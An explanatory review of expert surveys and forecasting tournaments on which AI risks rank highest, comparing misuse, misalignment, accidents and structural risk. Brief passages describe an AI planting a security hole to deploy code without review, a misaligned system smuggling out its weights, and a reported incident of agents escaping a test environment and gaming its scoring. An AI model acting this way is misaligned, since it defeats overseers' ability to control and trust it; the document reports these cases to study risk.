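# Which AI risks experts rank highest: evidence from surveys and forecasting tournaments

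## What the studies ask and what "highest risk" can mean

Researchers have surveyed specialists about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2016. Several of these surveys cover whether AI could kill millions of people, end human control over the future or wipe out humanity, and how that might happen. The answers bear on where money, research time and regulation should go, because guarding against a terrorist with a capable chatbot takes different measures from guarding against a system that resists its own developers. The two sets of measures can also conflict. A system that obeys its user will also obey a malicious one, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

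Researchers studying which AI risks experts rank highest have measured at least five different things. The same expert can rank the risks differently on different measures without contradicting herself.

### Four sources of risk

A risk source is the kind of thing that would cause an AI catastrophe. In 2019 most analysts recognised two, misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought this left out too much and added a structural perspective. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes (accidents, in the older terms) and structural risks.

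Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, as when a hacker gets an AI system's help to attack critical infrastructure.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes software and earns a reward for each change that goes live. Its developers want good code, but the system learns the goal of getting changes deployed. Once it has more permissions and less supervision, it plants a security hole that lets it deploy code without review.

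An accident is harm from an AI system's error or failure when no user is hostile and the system has no conflicting goal. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and black out a region because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance.

Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives or power, with no single culprit or fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. A government can wait in a crisis as long as some of its missiles and submarines would survive a first strike. If AI made those weapons much easier to track, even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to escalate first, without anyone misusing AI or any system malfunctioning.

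Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and do not cover everything. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a real case, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, although the crash looked like a failure of machine vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. The crash was therefore an accident with a structural cause, the pressure of competition.

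Authors also define the labels differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "accident" for any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, which includes misalignment. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin also classes takeover by a misaligned AI under "accident risks", and he counts nearly everything that follows from human decisions, including wars, as "misuse". Two studies' figures for "misuse" can therefore cover quite different sets of events.

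### AI-caused and AI-assisted catastrophe

Catastrophes also differ in how directly AI causes the harm. A catastrophe is AI-caused if the behaviour of AI systems is the direct cause, and AI-assisted if people do the damage by other means, such as a pathogen or a war, and AI made it possible or more likely. This distinction cuts across the four sources. The nuclear war in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is structural and AI-assisted, because the fighting need not involve AI. A massacre by autonomous weapons on a dictator's orders is misuse, but it is AI-caused because the AI systems do the killing.

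A catastrophe caused by a pathogen designed with AI help can be hard to classify. If a small group wants to start a pandemic, gets guidance from a chatbot, and does the laboratory work and the release itself, the catastrophe is AI-assisted. It would be AI-caused if a misaligned system designed the virus and arranged its release for its own ends. But suppose people tell an AI agent to kill as many people as it can, and the agent picks a virus, designs it and hires the laboratory. Reasonable respondents could classify this either way, because the people supplied the intent and the agent did almost everything else.

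Experts who classify AI risks also differ on this point. Shah and colleagues count help with biological weapons as a risk of AI and list it under misuse. The forum post *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (existential risk) separates catastrophes that AI causes "in itself" from those in which AI worsens some other danger, and puts dangerous pathogens in the second group. When a reader proposed a different arrangement, the post's author replied that the boundary was fuzzy.

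The choice can change an estimate considerably. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to extinction through the actions of AI systems themselves and a further 2% to extinction through a pathogen that people made with AI help. With the same beliefs, she could put the risk of extinction "from AI" at 1% or 3%, depending on whether she counts the pathogen.

### Five quantities behind a ranking

The easiest figure to collect is the share of respondents who are concerned about a risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on a 2023 survey of AI researchers, gives the share who found each of eleven scenarios "substantially" or "extremely" concerning. Respondents don't have to choose among the scenarios, so someone can rate all eleven extremely concerning. "Concerning" also has no unit, so one respondent may be judging likelihood, another the size of the harm, and a third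 how soon it will arrive.

Asking people to name their greatest worry forces them to choose one risk. The result is the share of people who name each risk first, which leaves out how they rank the others. If a hundred people all rank misuse second and split their first choices among five other risks, misuse scores zero.

Expected severity is the average size of the harm, weighted by probability. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts spread their probability for each risk over five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with a horizon of five years. Write p1 for the probability of level 1, and so on up to p5. Expected severity is then

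1 × p1 + 2 × p2 + 3 × p3 + 4 × p4 + 5 × p5.

Such a scale has a ceiling. The experts could count more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, so human extinction and a very expensive financial crash can both score 5. A single average also doesn't show whether a risk is likely but moderate or unlikely but severe. Martin avoids this problem by giving each scenario two scores from 1 to 10, one for likelihood and one for the chance that it ends in existential catastrophe, though he describes the scores as intuition and not rigorous analysis.

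Some researchers instead ask the respondent to assume that the catastrophe has happened and to say what caused it. The answer is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. For misalignment it is

P(misalignment was the cause | catastrophe) = P(catastrophe through misalignment) ÷ P(catastrophe).

Asking respondents to divide the total risk among causes shows how they rank the causes, but not how high they think the risk is. An optimist who puts the total chance of catastrophe at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 50% may both assign 60% of their total to misalignment. Both then rank misalignment first, but their probabilities of a misalignment catastrophe are 0.6% and 30%. If the shares have to add up to 100%, respondents must also assign each catastrophe with mixed causes to a single category. Estimates also tend to shift with the way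 researchers divide the options, an effect known as partition dependence.

The last quantity is the unconditional probability of an outcome by a date, such as extinction by 2100. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the forecasting tournament he helped run asked how likely each of several domains was to cause human extinction by various dates, and asked separately about lesser catastrophes. Of the five quantities, only this one gives both a level of risk and a deadline, but it still depends on the outcome named. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so its probability is at least as high as that of extinction alone and may be much higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a question from the 2023 survey of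 AI researchers about "future AI advances" causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording covers futures in which everybody survives, and a respondent could also read it to include the pathogen made with AI help.

### How one person can hold two rankings

Consider an invented respondent with firm views on two items, misinformation and misalignment. (Misinformation is a type of harm and not a risk source. MIT's list has one entry for systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently and another for people who run disinformation campaigns with AI.)

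She is nearly sure that misinformation will do real damage within five years. She puts 10% on level 2 of the severity scale, 50% on level 3, 35% on level 4 and 5% on level 5, so her expected severity is 0.2 + 1.5 + 1.4 + 0.25 = 3.35. She thinks misalignment will probably do little damage in that time. She puts 80% on level 1 and 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% on levels 2 to 5, for an expected severity of 1.37. She puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 4%. Misalignment accounts for 3 percentage points of that, misinformation for 0.01, and other causes for the rest.

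| What she is asked | Misinformation | Misalignment | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you? | Extremely | Substantially | Misinformation |
| Which worries you most? | Named | Not named | Misinformation |
| Expected severity over five years (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 1.37 | Misinformation |
| Share of the blame if AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.25% | 75% | Misalignment |
| Probability that it causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 3% | Misalignment |

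Survey questions about concern seldom define the word, and she may take them to ask what needs attention now. Her answers are then consistent. If "concern" meant expected deaths, her first two answers would be mistakes, because a 3% chance of killing eight billion people is 240 million deaths in expectation, and false news stories probably don't cause anywhere near that many. Readers therefore can't infer from the first three rows that she thinks misalignment is less likely than misinformation to cause extinction, or from the last two that misalignment is what worries her day to day.

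### Median and mean

To summarize a group's answers as one number, researchers can use the median or the mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose five people put the probability of extinction from misalignment at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, or average, is 19.2%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the person who answered 80% had answered 20% instead, the mean would fall to 7.2% and the median would still be 5%.

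Answers about extinction are often skewed in this way, because they cannot go below zero but can be far above it. The median better describes a typical respondent. But if each of the five is equally likely to have the right model of the world, one should adopt the mean, 19.2%, as the probability, and ignoring the person at 80% amounts to assuming that she is wrong.

The choice between median and mean can reverse a ranking. If the same five people put the probability of extinction from misuse at 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8%, the median and mean are both 7%. Misuse then ranks above misalignment by the median (7% to 5%) but below it by the mean (7% to 19.2%).

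Medians also need not add up to 100% when respondents divide 100% among several causes. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different cause and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every cause is 10%, for a total of 30%. The mean for every cause is about 33.3%, and the means do add up to 100%.

### Who answers

Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, surveyed people who had presented work at two large conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. AI safety and governance researchers study how advanced AI could go wrong and how developers and governments might prevent it. Many of them presumably entered the field because they already took the danger seriously.

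MIT's panel is broader, with AI risk practitioners from banks and other large companies, staff of national AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers. They took part in a Delphi study, a multi-round survey in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own.

Forecasting tournaments add two more groups, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call specialists and generalists in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The specialists, or domain experts, know a particular danger such as AI, nuclear weapons or disease. The generalists are superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes their record as covering short time horizons, and nobody has yet been able to check how well it carries over to questions about 2100. Researchers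 also survey members of the public, who claim no special knowledge, mainly to see how far expert opinion differs from everyone else's.

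## Machine-learning researchers rating a list of scenarios

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine-learning researchers about the future of AI in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It published the December 2024 results only in September 2026. The two latest surveys asked researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. False information ranked first both times. The two scenarios closest to misalignment were outside the top five in 2023, and in 2024 they were about 40 percentage points behind false information. Yet most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 called the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) very important, and harder than other problems in AI.

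### Whom AI Impacts asked

For its first two survey rounds, in 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 results. The 2016 round had 352 respondents and the 2022 round had 738, according to AI Impacts' summary page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The 2023 round was much larger. AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and tried to reach everyone who had published at any of the six venues in 2022. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The team had first piloted the survey on two small groups and offered $50 to only one of them. The paid group responded at a substantially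 higher rate, so the team offered the money to everyone.

Figures for the December 2024 round come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) answered. It then removed almost a quarter of these respondents because it had invited them by mistake, which left 1,580. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, mentions no such filter in its account of data preparation. The team had found some email addresses for that survey by searching beyond the publications, so some of its 2,778 respondents may also have been invited by mistake.

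Nearly all the 2023 questions repeated those of 2016 and 2022, but the scenario ratings were new, so they can't be compared with earlier results. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts showed most questions to a random subset of respondents, and 1,345 people rated the scenarios. Because they were chosen at random, their answers should be within about two or three percentage points of those all 2,778 respondents would have given.

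### The ratings in 2023 and 2024

The table gives the share of researchers who said that a scenario deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. For 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* states exact shares for the five highest scenarios. Six of the eleven scenarios had shares above half, and AI Impacts puts the lowest share at a third or more. So one of the six scenarios without an exact 2023 figure scored between 50% and 71%, and the other five scored between 33% and 50%. The 2024 shares come from Portfolio, which gave one range for three of the scenarios and no figure for four others.

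| Scenario | Risk source | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | Misuse | 86% | 83% |
| Manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion | Misuse | 79% | 77% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | Misuse | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | Misuse | 73% | 69–72% |
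| AI worsens economic inequality | Structural risk | 71% | 69–72% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful | Misalignment | 33–71% | 46% |
| An AI system with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe | Misalignment | 33–71% | 43% |
| Biased AI systems make injustice worse | Accident | 33–71% | – |
| Near-full automation leaves most people without economic power | Structural risk | 33–71% | – |
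| Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning | Structural risk | 33–71% | – |
| People spend time with AI systems and less with each other | Structural risk | 33–71% | – |

The results of the two rounds look similar. If about half of the 1,580 respondents rated the scenarios in 2024, as in 2023, chance alone could produce a three-point difference between rounds, and no known change is clearly larger than that. At least one of the two misalignment scenarios must have been below 50% in 2023 as well, because only one of the six scenarios without exact figures was above 50%.

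Misuse and structural risk have four scenarios each, misalignment has two and accidents have one. Some of these assignments are debatable. "Manipulation of public opinion" doesn't specify who does the manipulating. It is misuse if a government or a campaign directs the system, but misalignment if the system manipulates people for its own ends. It could also be structural, if companies competing for attention build recommendation systems that shift opinion without anyone planning it. Moving this scenario out of misuse would make structural risk the most common source on the list. Biased hiring software counts here as an accident because nobody has to intend the harm, although it may only repeat an employer's existing habits. The four highest-rated scenarios in 2023 can all be read as misuse.

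Having fewer scenarios on the list doesn't automatically lower a risk source's ratings, because respondents didn't have to choose among scenarios. But the list omits races between AI developers and wars that AI makes more likely, the structural risks that governance researchers most often discuss in connection with catastrophe. It also omits accidents in which a system fails at a task that many lives depend on, such as running a power grid. Researchers may worry a great deal about these risks, but they could report this only under "other".

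Several of the scenarios also lie outside the respondents' field. Machine-learning researchers have some authority on whether a system's goals can go wrong, but no obvious advantage over economists on inequality or over political scientists on how dictators keep control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges more generally that AI researchers making forecasts may lack both forecasting skill and expertise in the non-technical factors that shape what happens.

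### Why concern is hard to interpret

A concern rating mixes likelihood, severity and nearness, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that the results cannot separate the first two. But if researchers had rated severity alone, a misalignment scenario that explicitly ends in catastrophe should have scored above fake videos. In 2024 it scored 40 points below them. It also scored slightly below the other misalignment scenario, in which AI systems with the wrong goals only become very powerful. This suggests that likelihood or nearness mattered a good deal, unless most researchers think false information would itself be ruinous, which some may.

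Because the question covered only the next thirty years, a researcher's ratings could depend on how soon they expected powerful AI. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast in October 2023 gave a 50% chance by 2047, which implies only a little more than an even chance by 2053, when the thirty-year window ended. The combined forecast for automating all occupations was much later, with a 50% chance by 2116. A researcher who expected powerful AI in the 2060s could rate a misalignment catastrophe as no concern "over the next thirty years" and still think it the worst outcome AI might ever cause.

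Suppose a researcher sees a 55% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2053 and a 10% chance that, if it arrives, it causes a catastrophe by that date. Her estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.55 × 0.10, or 5.5%. But she can be certain that AI will spread false information, because it already does.

By December 2024, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved earlier, to 2042, according to Portfolio. That put more of the danger inside the window, but the shares for both misalignment scenarios were still below half. The exact 2023 shares for these scenarios are not given, so one can't tell whether the earlier date raised their ratings.

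Adding the "substantial" and "extreme" ratings together also hides how many researchers chose each. For example, 30% of researchers might call one scenario extreme and 15% call it substantial, while 15% call another extreme and 55% call it substantial. The second would rank higher on the combined measure, by 70% to 45%, although twice as many researchers gave the first the strongest rating. This could well happen with misalignment, on which researchers disagree sharply, so ranking scenarios by their share of extreme ratings might produce a different order.

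A low ranking also doesn't imply a low probability of disaster. In the same 2023 survey, half of respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from future AI advances at 5% or more.

### Important and hard, but not more urgent

AI Impacts has asked separately about misalignment since 2016, using an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that a very capable system will pursue the objective it has, and that people are bad at writing down everything they care about, so they will get what they asked for rather than what they want. Respondents read a summary of the argument, then said whether it identifies an important problem, how hard that problem is compared with others in AI, and how valuable it is to work on it today.

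In 2023, 41% of respondents called the AI alignment problem very important, and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. On difficulty, 36% said it was harder than other problems in AI, and 21% said it was much harder. But respondents did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

These answers are compatible with misalignment's low place among the scenarios because the questions make different comparisons. The alignment questions compare alignment with other research problems, such as getting a robot to fold laundry. The scenario question compares a possible catastrophe with other concerns, such as deepfakes and dictators. A researcher can think that alignment is harder than robotics and still be more concerned about deepfakes than about misalignment.

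Russell's problem is also broader than the two misalignment scenarios. A system that does what its user literally asked for causes minor trouble long before it becomes dangerous, and anyone who has trained a model on a badly chosen reward has seen a small version of the problem. Respondents could therefore call it very important without expecting catastrophe. They had also just read a persuasive argument for taking the problem seriously, with no rebuttal, which may have affected their answers. AI Impacts gave no such argument for the scenarios on its list.

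Other answers from 2023 suggest that many researchers doubted AI systems would seek power. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Over 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that they would frequently behave in ways that surprise humans. Respondents rated taking actions to gain power the least likely of the eleven, and it was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points out that power-seeking is central to a leading argument that AI could cause extinction. Many researchers apparently accepted the first steps of that argument (capable systems that pursue goals in ways nobody planned) but doubted that the systems would seek power. If so,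 they had a reason to call alignment a real problem and still rate the catastrophe lower than problems they could already see.

The researchers were also not confident that people would notice a problem in time. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users of typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

Many also thought that concerns about future AI risks come largely from misunderstandings of AI research. When AI Impacts asked how far this was the case, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, and Portfolio reports 72% for the 2024 round. These figures are only limited evidence of worry about misalignment, because AI Impacts defined safety research broadly. Its definition included research on making AI systems easier to interpret,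 on formally verifying them, on policies for sharing AI's benefits and on long-term existential risk. One version of the 2023 question also included work on bias, and the answers hardly changed. Someone who cared only about discrimination or interpretability could therefore support giving safety research a higher priority.

Most plausibly, typical machine-learning researchers in 2023 saw misalignment as a real and difficult technical problem but doubted that it would cause a disaster within thirty years. These answers don't show how they would have ranked it if asked only about extinction.

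### Who is missing

The response rate was 15%, so the results could be far from the views of everyone invited if nonrespondents differed from respondents. For example, if 86% of respondents worried about false information but only 60% of nonrespondents did, the share among everyone invited would be 0.15 × 86 + 0.85 × 60, or about 64%.

AI Impacts kept its description of the survey vague in the invitations, so that people already anxious about AI would have no special reason to open it. It also checked for bias in who took the survey and who answered particular questions, and found none that would change the results much. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

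These checks are useful, but they work best on traits that the team could observe. Even if professors and doctoral students reply equally often, the worried people in both groups may be more willing to answer than their calmer colleagues. Some people declined to take part because of the questions, including Thomas Dietterich, a well-known machine-learning researcher who read them in 2023, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

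Such a bias would probably affect the levels of the ratings more than their order. If anxious researchers are more likely to answer, the ratings of all eleven scenarios rise, and the ranking changes only if some rise more than others. Dietterich's case suggests that sceptics of catastrophe are the most likely to drop out. That would raise the ratings for misalignment more than those for deepfakes or inequality, which many of those sceptics also worry about. Correcting for the bias would move misalignment even further down the list. Nobody has measured this effect, so its direction is a guess.

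Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers from the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because these companies have been publishing less and less at the venues from which the sample is drawn. These researchers work most closely with the strongest systems, and much of what they know is not public.

It is hard to say how their answers would change the ranking. Employees may know of misaligned behaviour that outsiders have not seen, but their careers and shares depend on the technology, which could lead them to rate its risks lower. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom talk openly about human extinction. But according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report by SMARTmania,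 Palisade found these people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented among them. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

### A survey that compares risk sources directly

The December 2024 survey came before an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to trick it, according to the investigation that SMARTmania summarizes. The incident is close to the problem Russell described and might have changed some researchers' minds.

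In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a smaller, later survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The survey was almost certainly a poll of 103 researchers that the online publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, because the results match. In that poll, 39.2% wanted slower development and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, a total of 54.9%.

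Unlike AI Impacts, Cybernews had respondents compare sources of risk directly, asking which would be the greatest over the next ten years. The figures appear in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, and the numbers of people below are calculated from its percentages.

| Greatest risk over the next ten years | Share | People (of 103) |
|---|---|---|
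| Misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation | 37.9% | 39 |
| Structural effects, such as concentrated power, economic disruption and weaker institutions | 28.2% | 29 |
| Misalignment | 20.4% | 21 |
| Any other answer | 13.5% | 14 |

The sample is too small to settle the order of the top two scenarios, because a lead of ten people could easily be chance even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random. Misuse's lead of 18 people over misalignment is harder to explain by chance, but there is no sign that the sample was random. Playtech gives no response rate. The participants included people who had only contributed to preprints, so the entry requirements were looser than for the AI Impacts surveys. About 44% of participants were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America.

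The grouping of the options also favored misuse, which combined three quite different dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. The last two resemble scenarios near the top of the AI Impacts list. If Cybernews had listed the three separately, the 39 people who chose misuse would probably have divided among them, and structural effects might have come first. However, structural effects also combined several dangers and could have been split in the same way.

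Misuse still came ahead of misalignment in both the Cybernews poll and the AI Impacts ratings, despite different questions, time horizons and samples. Yet most of the 103 Cybernews respondents took the risk of uncontrolled AI seriously. Asked whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called it very plausible and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Only about two in ten had named misalignment as the greatest risk of the next ten years, so at least half of those who gave such a high chance of catastrophe must have named something else.

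## AI researchers naming their own greatest worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers afterwards. Cybernews, by contrast, had its respondents choose from options it had written. Malicious use came first in the UCL survey, at 10.6%, and only about 3% of researchers named existential risk.

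The team collected the answers in June and July 2024 and published a first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the following March. Tech Brew points out in *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

### How the team collected and sorted the answers

The team drew its sample from arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. It gathered 43,325 articles posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed 99,516 of their 165,226 authors, chosen at random. The authors included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who apply it, so the sample was broader than the one AI Impacts drew from six leading venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging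 Face, had criticised AI Impacts in Scientific American for leaving out conferences on AI ethics.

Of the people invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, keeping only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. About 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. The survey was available only in English.

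O'Donovan and colleagues give the UCL survey's response rate as 7.6%, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of its own surveys, puts UCL's rate at 4%, counting only the responses analysed, and contrasts it with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. A fairer comparison counts everyone who finished, which was about 5% of those invited by UCL and 14% of those invited by AI Impacts. A likely reason for this still large gap is that AI Impacts paid its respondents and UCL didn't. AI Impacts also objects that UCL reported no effort to reduce or measure bias in who responded. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, but nobody knows whether this made the figure for existential risk too high or too low.

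The open question got 3,718 answers. Topic-finding software proved unhelpful, so the team sorted them by hand. One researcher labelled a tenth of the answers, and the team then refined the labels into 51 categories. Each answer could go in up to three categories, so a fear that companies would replace workers to raise profits could count under both jobs and profit motives. The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer was placed in about 1.4 categories. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes being the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The team does not report how often two coders agreed.

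### The ranking

| Rank | Code | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious use | 10.6% |
| 2 | "Misuse" (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| 3 | Misinformation | 8.8% |
| 4 | Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| 5 | Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| 6 | General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| 7 | Hype | 5.1% |
| 8 | Bias | 4.5% |
| 9 (tied with three others) | Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| 13 | Power concentration | 3.9% |
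| 16 | Existential risk | 3.4% |

No single worry dominates, and much of the ranking depends on the answers of very few people. Alignment and control is about four answers ahead of power concentration. Out of 3,718 answers, bias, in eighth place, received only about 40 more than existential risk, in sixteenth.

The second code, "misuse", is easy to misread because deliberate harm falls under a separate code, "malicious use". If a hospital relied on a chatbot for diagnoses it had never been tested on, UCL's definition would count that as "misuse", although the usual division of risk sources would count it as an accident.

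The coders could not always distinguish between the two. O'Donovan and colleagues' sample answer for "misuse" describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam writes that few respondents described a particular use, which left their meaning unclear. Some of the 9.9% therefore probably had criminals or hostile governments in mind, but there is no way to tell how many.

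### What happens when related codes are combined

A worry ranks lower when the coders split it into several codes. Alignment and existential risk would together make up 7.4% of answers if no answer had both codes, which would put them fourth, just ahead of jobs. If every answer about existential risk also had the alignment code, the combined share would be 4.0%.

Some answers had more than one code, so adding the shares for several codes can overstate how many answers they cover. The shares for malicious use, "misuse", overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, about two percentage points more than the nearly 25% of answers that O'Donovan and colleagues report had at least one of the four. The totals below are likewise upper limits.

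| Risk source | Codes added together | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Bias, performance, black box, overuse, uncritical use, lack of human oversight | 20.5% |
| Structural risk | Jobs, power concentration, inequality, profit motives, tech companies | 20.1% |
| Misuse (deliberate) | Malicious use, manipulation, fraud | 13.4% |
| Misalignment | Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 12.0% |

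The table leaves out UCL's "misuse" and misinformation because each could belong to more than one source. If both are counted as deliberate, misuse comes first with 32.1%. If both are counted as accidents (people using AI badly and chatbots making things up), accidents have 39.2% and misuse stays at 13.4%. The order of the top sources therefore depends on how one interprets answers that were often only a few words long.

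Misalignment has the lowest total either way, as it did among the three sources that Cybernews listed. Its 12.0% is also generous, because it includes vague answers, such as one respondent calling AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) "the most interesting one". But misalignment is only 1.4 points below the narrow version of misuse, and different overlaps could reverse their order.

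### Comparing researchers with the public

UCL also let researchers tick as many possible harms as they liked from a list taken from a 2023 Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey of adults in Great Britain. Tech Brew reports the researchers' percentages.

| Possible harm | Researchers, June–July 2024 | British public, July–October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and fake news | 77% | 68% |
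| Use of personal data without consent | 65% | 72% |
| More cybercrime | 59% | 60% |

Researchers and the public had the same top three worries, although researchers ranked misinformation first and the public ranked personal data first. Researchers ranked reduced social interaction fourth (47%), while the public ranked worse customer service fourth.

ONS asked how AI could harm "your life", while UCL asked about "people's lives". This may explain part of the nine-point difference, because a researcher who is confident of spotting fake news could still tick it as a danger to others. UCL's sample was also international, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between their UK respondents and the rest on major issues.

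On the list, 77% of the researchers ticked misinformation, but only 8.8% of those who answered the open question named it as their greatest worry. For personal data, the shares were 65% and 4.0%, if one takes privacy as the matching code. Any single worry scores low on the open question, so the 10.6% for malicious use is a fairer comparison for the 3% for existential risk than the 86% for false information in the 2023 AI Impacts ratings.

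Pew Research Center (2025), a US polling organisation, found larger differences between experts and the public in 2024. Its experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work at any of 21 AI conferences, some of them on business, policy or ethics. Pew did not weight their answers, so the results describe only those who responded. Similar shares of experts (70%) and US adults (66%) were extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information. But far fewer experts than members of the public were that concerned about job losses (25% against 56%) or loss of human connection (37% against 57%).

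Job losses were far behind inaccurate information as a concern among Pew's experts, but less than two percentage points behind misinformation in UCL's open question. Perhaps fewer experts worry about job losses, but those who do are more likely to name them as their greatest worry. The two samples are too different to be sure.

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) also compared AI scientists with the public, but they sorted people by their overall view of AI's risks and benefits. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the study, 40.9% of scientists and 21.2% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits. This grouping doesn't show which risks either side ranks highest. The survey answers probably date from 2022 or earlier, because the study closely matches one in Bao's doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).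 The dissertation found that scientists and the public perceived similar levels of risk but that scientists expected more benefit.

### Differences among the researchers

In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%). Almost nobody in companies mentioned the environment, compared with 2% in universities and research organisations. According to Karanam, about the same share of researchers in universities and industry named existential risk.

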